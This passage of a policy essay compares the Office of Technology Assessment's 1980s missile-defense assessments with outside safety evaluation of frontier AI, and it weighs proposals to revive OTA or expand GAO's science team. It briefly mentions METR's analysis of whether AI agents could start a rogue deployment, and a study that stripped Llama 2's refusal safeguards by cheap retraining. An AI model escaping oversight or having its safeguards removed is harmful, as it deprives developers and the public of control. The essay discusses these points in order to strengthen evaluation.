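Expertise is harder to obtain. In late 2025, probably only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Many other qualified people have worked for a developer or own shares in one, and employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly. Independence rules that excluded all of them might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, letting recent employees of a developer work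 on narrow technical questions while someone without such ties leads the audit. OTA similarly included experts with a stake in the result on its panels, with the crucial difference that the panelists did not write the report.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. That board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can punish them for bad work. The AI version would draw many of its board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and would have several sources of money. Having several sources matters because Congress can shut down an overseer, as it did OTA. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting board and transferred its duties to another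 regulator. The Senate dropped the provision only after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill.

### Governments as interested parties

Government evaluators seem to avoid many of these problems because they don't need a developer's money. Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year when Brundage and colleagues wrote, far more than any private evaluator. But governments also want AI companies to succeed. In February 2025 Britain announced the institute's present name and new focus on security together with an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

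The American testing center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. The findings may well be correct, but a reader in another country has good reason to want a second opinion.

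In 1984, the executive branch promoted SDI and a congressional office assessed it, so the assessors did not work for the officials whose program they were judging. Government AI evaluators are in a worse position because they usually work for the same administration that buys and promotes the technology. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms under public oversight, partly to keep any one institution from having too much power over AI. They also suggest that several governments could help appoint the overseers. Testing by countries with different interests would also help, since those countries are unlikely to share the same bias.

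Congress could also use its own assessors again. It never repealed the law that created OTA, so it would only have to fund the agency and appoint a new Board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to restart OTA, but the final budget omitted that money and increased GAO's funding instead. GAO has published nearly 40 technology assessments since then, but it has no bipartisan board. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49 percent. That May, 34 House members, all Democrats, again requested $6 million for OTA.

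## Where the comparison with AI fails

Like OTA, AI evaluators face secrecy, a self-interested sponsor and the lack of a realistic test. But they are asking a different question about a different kind of business, and nobody is waiting for their answer as Congress waited for OTA's. Some of these differences only change how an evaluator should use OTA's methods, while others remove something OTA's influence depended on.

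### Whether a system works and whether it is dangerous

OTA asked whether a missile defense would work, while an AI evaluator asks whether a model that already works could do serious harm. A reassuring answer to the evaluator's question is much harder to support.

A missile defense works only if many parts work at once. Suppose it depends on ten, such as sensors that can pick out warheads and satellites that can survive an attack, and each has a 90 percent chance of working. If those chances are independent, the whole defense has about a 35 percent chance of working. An assessor who finds one essential part that probably won't work can tell Congress most of what it needs to know.

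A single failure can be enough for a dangerous technology to cause a disaster. If a model could contribute to a disaster in ten independent ways, each with a 5 percent chance, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them happens. An evaluator who rules out one of the ten lowers that estimate only to about 37 percent, and may not have thought of the other nine.

OTA's way of arguing still works for each danger separately. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. If the agents lacked any one of these, that danger would largely disappear, just as SDI would have failed without working software. But the evaluator has to repeat the analysis for every danger.

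Uncertainty about whether a system works safely has less effect on AI releases than it had on SDI. *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)*, a Congressional Research Service briefing from around the start of 1988, describes a 1985 law that barred the government from deploying SDI until the President certified that it could survive a determined attack and would cost less to maintain than to defeat. Congress would then have to authorize the money separately. OTA's finding that nobody could show the system would survive therefore counted against deployment. Congress has passed no such law for AI models, so a developer can usually release a model even if an evaluator reports that nobody can tell whether it is safe.

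Some of OTA's other security studies are closer to the question AI evaluators ask. In 1993 OTA estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, spread over Washington on a clear, calm night, could kill between 1 million and 3 million people, more than it expected a one-megaton hydrogen bomb to kill. It also described the steps a country would have to complete to build such a weapon and considered which were hardest. An evaluator who wants to know how much a model would help a terrorist needs a similar list, because help with an easy step adds little danger. But these studies had no single sponsor like SDIO, so they are less useful as examples of how to deal with such a sponsor.

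### What the sponsor wants people to believe

SDIO wanted Congress to believe that missile defense would perform well, so OTA knew which of SDIO's claims to distrust. A 1984 Army test, in which an interceptor hit a dummy warhead in space, shows how strong the temptation to exaggerate could be. Ten years later, GAO found that for earlier tests in the series, the Army had planned to set off an explosion near the target if the interceptor narrowly missed, to fool Soviet observers. The Army had dropped that plan before the successful test, but it had also heated the target for that test and turned it sideways, which made it easier for the interceptor to detect.

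An AI developer wants customers and investors to think its models are very capable, and it wants regulators to think they are safe. Both aims often concern the same ability. A model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software gives a security company a reason to buy it and a government a reason to restrict it. Some critics also suspect developers of exaggerating the dangers to make their products sound more powerful.

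An assessor of SDI could generally trust the sponsor when it admitted a weakness, since the sponsor gained nothing by the admission. That rule is less reliable for AI, because a company that says its model is dangerous can also be advertising how powerful the model is. Calls for regulation are ambiguous too, since a company could sincerely want a law but prefer a weak one. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), an article in favor of reviving the agency, describes AI companies as "practically begging" for regulation while their lobbyists circulate draft bills in Congress. One draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

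The mixed motives give evaluators one advantage, which is that they can compare what a company tells different audiences. If a company tells investors that its agents can work unsupervised for days, but tells regulators that they could not cause trouble for long without supervision, an evaluator can ask how both can be true. METR did something similar when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report.

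### Who pays for the technology

Congress was both OTA's client and SDI's only source of money. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Reagan requested $1.8 billion for SDI in fiscal year 1985, and his requests rose to $5.2 billion by fiscal year 1988. Congress cut every request, by 22 percent in the first of those years and 31 percent in the last. SDI's funding still grew from $1.4 billion to $3.6 billion, more than two and a half times the original amount.

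OTA's influence on this is hard to judge. Carter's paper came out about six months before Congress settled SDI's first budget, and the program's opponents quoted OTA constantly. But members had other reasons to limit funding, including the federal deficit and the risk of breaking the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Through fiscal year 1988, they mostly reduced the total and let the Defense Department decide what to cut. If they had followed OTA's technical arguments closely, they would more likely have moved money toward work OTA thought SDIO was neglecting, such as dependable software or realistic decoys.

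OTA also did not invent the tests that Congress wrote into law. They closely resembled ones that Paul Nitze, then the President's arms control adviser, had proposed in a speech in February 1985, seven months before OTA's first full assessment. Several months before OTA delivered its classified study, the Senate Armed Services Committee said in its report on the fiscal 1988 defense bill that it had seen no evidence that SDI met any of the tests.

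SDI's later budgets don't suggest that OTA had a large effect either. The budget stopped growing after OTA published its 1988 report, and stayed at about $3.6 billion for two years. It fell to about $2.9 billion in 1991, as the Cold War was ending, but rose to about $4.1 billion in 1992, after the Gulf War made missile defense popular again. OTA probably gave skeptical members of Congress better reasons for cuts they already wanted, but there is no good evidence that it decided the budget in any year.

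OTA had a client with a decision to make, which mattered more than OTA's effect on any one budget. Congress adopted its criteria for SDI in November 1985, and the following month it ordered a study of, among other things, whether the system could survive an attack. OTA was therefore supplying facts for a decision that Congress had already said it would make, and SDIO had to ask Congress for more money every year.

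SDI would have had no money if Congress had not voted to fund it. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so they can continue unless Congress passes a law to restrict them. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $350 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers for AI, whereas SDI cost about $30 billion over its entire life.

An AI evaluator therefore has to find someone who can act on its findings, which may be a company's board, a federal agency or a state government. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in a single year. OTA never had to serve readers like these. An evaluator writing for them can't assume that they have technically trained staff or access to confidential information.

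### Faster releases and more developers

Members of Congress could read the classified version of OTA's last SDI study 20 months after ordering it, and the public could read most of it after 29 months. METR initially estimated that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold before Congress could read a study that took as long, and about eighteenfold before the public could.

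Even in the 1980s, some members of Congress complained that OTA was too slow. But some parts of its studies lasted longer than others. OTA's descriptions of SDIO's plans were obsolete within a few years because SDIO changed the plans. Its argument about software lasted much longer because it would have applied to almost any defense whose first real test was a nuclear war. AI evaluators could likewise separate work that is likely to last from work that will soon be out of date. A study of whether developers can trust what a model writes in its reasoning might stay useful through several generations of models, but scores on a hacking test probably won't.

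Germany's parliament has kept its office of technology assessment, which, according to Transformer, published a study of generative AI six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. So a parliamentary office can work much faster than OTA did, at least if it relies on public information and doesn't have to negotiate for access or clearance.

The number of developers is a harder problem than speed. SDI was one program under one office, and if Congress had stopped it, no American company would have put its own missile defense into orbit. Several companies build frontier AI models, each with its own secrets, and a finding about one company's safeguards is very weak evidence about another's. Showing that the most careful developer is safe also helps little if a less careful one is only a few months behind.

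Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, which almost completely solves the access problem OTA faced. An evaluator can test such a model for as long as necessary, inspect its internals and publish everything without the developer's permission. But the developer can't withdraw the model if the evaluator finds something alarming, and users can remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, after which it rarely refused harmful requests. Assessing such models is therefore most useful before release, when outsiders still depend on the developer for access.

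### OTA's ordinary studies

The secret defense studies were unusual for OTA. The office produced nearly 750 publications of all kinds, on subjects that included energy, transportation, agriculture and health care, according to Physics Today. Apart from the ten or so strategic studies, most relied on public evidence.

*What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) cites as an example OTA's study of lie detectors, which is a good model for assessing many uses of AI. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely on federal employees, and a House committee asked OTA whether the tests worked. OTA reviewed the published research and found that, in studies of real criminal investigations, examiners correctly identified an average of about 86 percent of guilty people but wrongly classified about 19 percent of innocent people as deceptive. The results varied enormously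 from study to study.

OTA pointed out that screening employees is very different from questioning suspects, because most employees have done nothing wrong. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 workers are stealing. At those average rates, a polygraph would catch about nine of them and accuse about 190 honest workers. OTA concluded that research had not shown that polygraphs were valid for screening. Five years later, Congress barred most private employers from using them for that purpose.

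An assessor could use much the same method to check an AI system that screens job applicants or flags welfare fraud. The important facts are how often the system is wrong, whom it is wrong about, and what happens to those people. Gathering these facts doesn't require a security clearance, and readers who disagree with the conclusion can consult the same studies.

OTA also studied automation. In a 1984 report on computerized manufacturing, it wrote that robots and similar machines were unlikely to cause much unemployment nationally in the near future, but might worsen it in regions that depended on metalworking, such as the Great Lakes states. Congress needs the same kind of distinction for AI and jobs, because small average job losses nationally can hide serious losses in a few places or occupations.

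OTA's missile defense studies are a weak model for questions about the use of AI in settings such as hiring. Their panels consisted mostly of scientists, engineers and military experts, which made sense when the question was whether a laser could destroy a rocket. But employees, managers, patients and applicants rejected by a computer have much of the relevant knowledge about AI at work. They also have to live with the results, so it would be unreasonable to ask them to accept a conclusion about their own jobs based on evidence they can't see. Whether a hiring system is fair also depends partly on what people mean by fairness, which access to the developer can't settle.

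The ordinary studies also had faults. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints that OTA treated ethical and social effects inconsistently and never developed a good way to include the views of ordinary people. One former staff member called the charge that OTA left citizens out "outrageous." Another, Fred Wood, agreed that public participation was a basic principle of OTA's work, but admitted that the process took a lot of time and could still fall short of full balance. OTA mostly heard from organized groups, and many people affected by AI don't belong to one.

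Studying AI's effect on jobs still involves some secrecy, because AI companies hold the best records of how people use their products, and those records contain private conversations. But an assessor rarely needs to read the conversations. Totals by occupation or task would often be enough, and a company can release those without revealing much that would help a competitor.

### Proposals to rebuild OTA's work in Congress

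*Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), a Harvard paper, sets out three ways for Congress to regain this kind of help. Congress could enlarge GAO's science team and give it more independence, revive OTA with new rules, or do both and have each specialize.

On October 29, 2026, four House Democrats, led by Mark Takano, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to bring OTA back as the Congressional Office of Technology. Takano said in the announcement that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" (Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities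 or industry for up to a year. Similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses, and this one will expire in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill doesn't specify a budget, and supporters most recently requested only $6 million. Transformer puts OTA's last annual budget at about $45 million in today's money, and quotes an estimate by Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million.

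Supporters tried to fix OTA's weaknesses in a 2023 version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023). Any member, not just a committee, could have requested a study. Staff could have given briefings and advice on draft laws without waiting for the Board. The office would have tried to do equal numbers of studies for each party, and the leaders of both parties would have chosen the Board together. These are sensible answers to the complaints that OTA was slow, remote from most members and biased.

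The alternative is GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. GAO set it up in 2019 with 49 people and planned to expand it to 140, and by Transformer's count it now has more than 100. The main differences between the two options are:

| | Revived OTA, under the 2023 bill | Larger GAO science team |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request a study? | Any member or committee | Mainly committees and subcommittees |
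| Does a board of members oversee it? | Yes, half from each party | No |
| Can it demand documents from private companies? | Yes, if the Board votes for a subpoena | Only in limited cases |
| How many staff does it have now? | None | More than 100 |

CSPO's *Give STAA a Chance*, from a science policy center at Arizona State University, argues that the GAO team should take the lead because it already has the structure, the knowledge and GAO's nonpartisan reputation. R Street Institute's *Technology assessment* adds that without a board to approve each project and report, GAO can work faster and politicians have fewer chances to interfere. The team can also borrow staff from the rest of GAO. R Street is a free-market think tank, so support for technology assessment is not limited to liberals.

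GAO's reputation may not protect the team, however. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office says GAO has no authority over it. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut GAO's budget by 25 percent. In November Senate Republicans proposed $860 million, an increase of almost 6 percent (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Congress has until December 11 to agree on a budget or extend the current one. If Congress adopts the House cut, the science team could lose staff because of a dispute unrelated to science.

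### The case against a new office

Since 1995, opponents have mainly argued that OTA duplicated other agencies' work and was biased. Representative Frank Lucas, a Republican who was in Congress when OTA closed, repeated both arguments in 2019, according to an account posted by Rep. Casten (2019).

The duplication argument has not held up well. In the 1995 debate, Representative Ron Packard said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could "do the same thing as OTA," but for years they did not. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress used the National Academies more for a short time after OTA closed, then returned to its earlier pattern. GAO published its first technology assessment, on using biometrics for border security, in 2002. It completed 16 from 2002 to 2019, about as many as OTA used to produce in a year. The argument is stronger now that GAO has a team of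 more than 100 people. Both the 2023 and 2026 bills would require a new office to coordinate with GAO.

The charge of bias is harder to dismiss because of how OTA chose some of its experts on SDI. A new office would face the same suspicion as soon as it published unwelcome findings about AI. Appointing the Board jointly would help, but only if enough Republicans wanted the office to exist.

A less familiar objection is that Congress already has enough advice. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, suggests that the members who understand technology tend not to sit on the most powerful committees, and that Congress may need to reform its committees instead of hiring another adviser. The objection has some merit. At a hearing of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, one member described the committee's expert staff, many of them with doctorates, as a resource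 for offices across the House. But the same member said the staff could not replace OTA, because much of what the committee hears comes from people with a point of view, and someone has to sort through it.

For AI, most of those people work for companies with a lot of money at stake. Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which comes to more than 350. These lobbyists work on many subjects besides AI, but they outnumber GAO's science team by more than three to one, and committee reform would not change that.

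The most useful criticism comes from a supporter, Erica Goldman, who argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that scientific advice affects decisions only if people find it credible, fair and relevant to what they are deciding, and that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually damage the others. In her view, OTA earned a reputation for credibility and fairness but never achieved relevance.

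The two-week rule is meant to make the new office relevant, but it could cause the problem that Cash and Clark describe. In two weeks, an analyst can explain what an AI risk report means or which parts of it experts dispute, but can't do the kind of work OTA did on SDI, which took dozens of outside reviewers and more than a year. If members came to see quick answers as the office's main product, they might stop funding the longer studies. Staff on short leave from AI companies could make this worse, since they would know the subject well but might be reluctant to criticize an employer they were about to rejoin.

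Neither proposal would give Congress its own way of testing frontier models. The 1972 law still forbids OTA to run laboratories or test facilities, and the 2023 bill would not have changed that. GAO's legal right to see documents applies mainly to federal agencies, so GAO would depend on AI companies' cooperation much as METR does. A revived OTA would have one advantage in getting documents, because its Board could subpoena a company for the full text of a report that the public can read only in part. The old Board never had to use that power against the Defense Department, which depended on Congress for its money. A new Board might have to use it against AI companies, because they don't depend on Congress for theirs.

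The best time politically to revive OTA may also be a risky one. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and most of the bill's sponsors are Democrats. The party could probably fund a small office with little Republican support. But Republicans closed the first OTA within a year of taking control of Congress, and they could close a second one if they saw it as a Democratic project.
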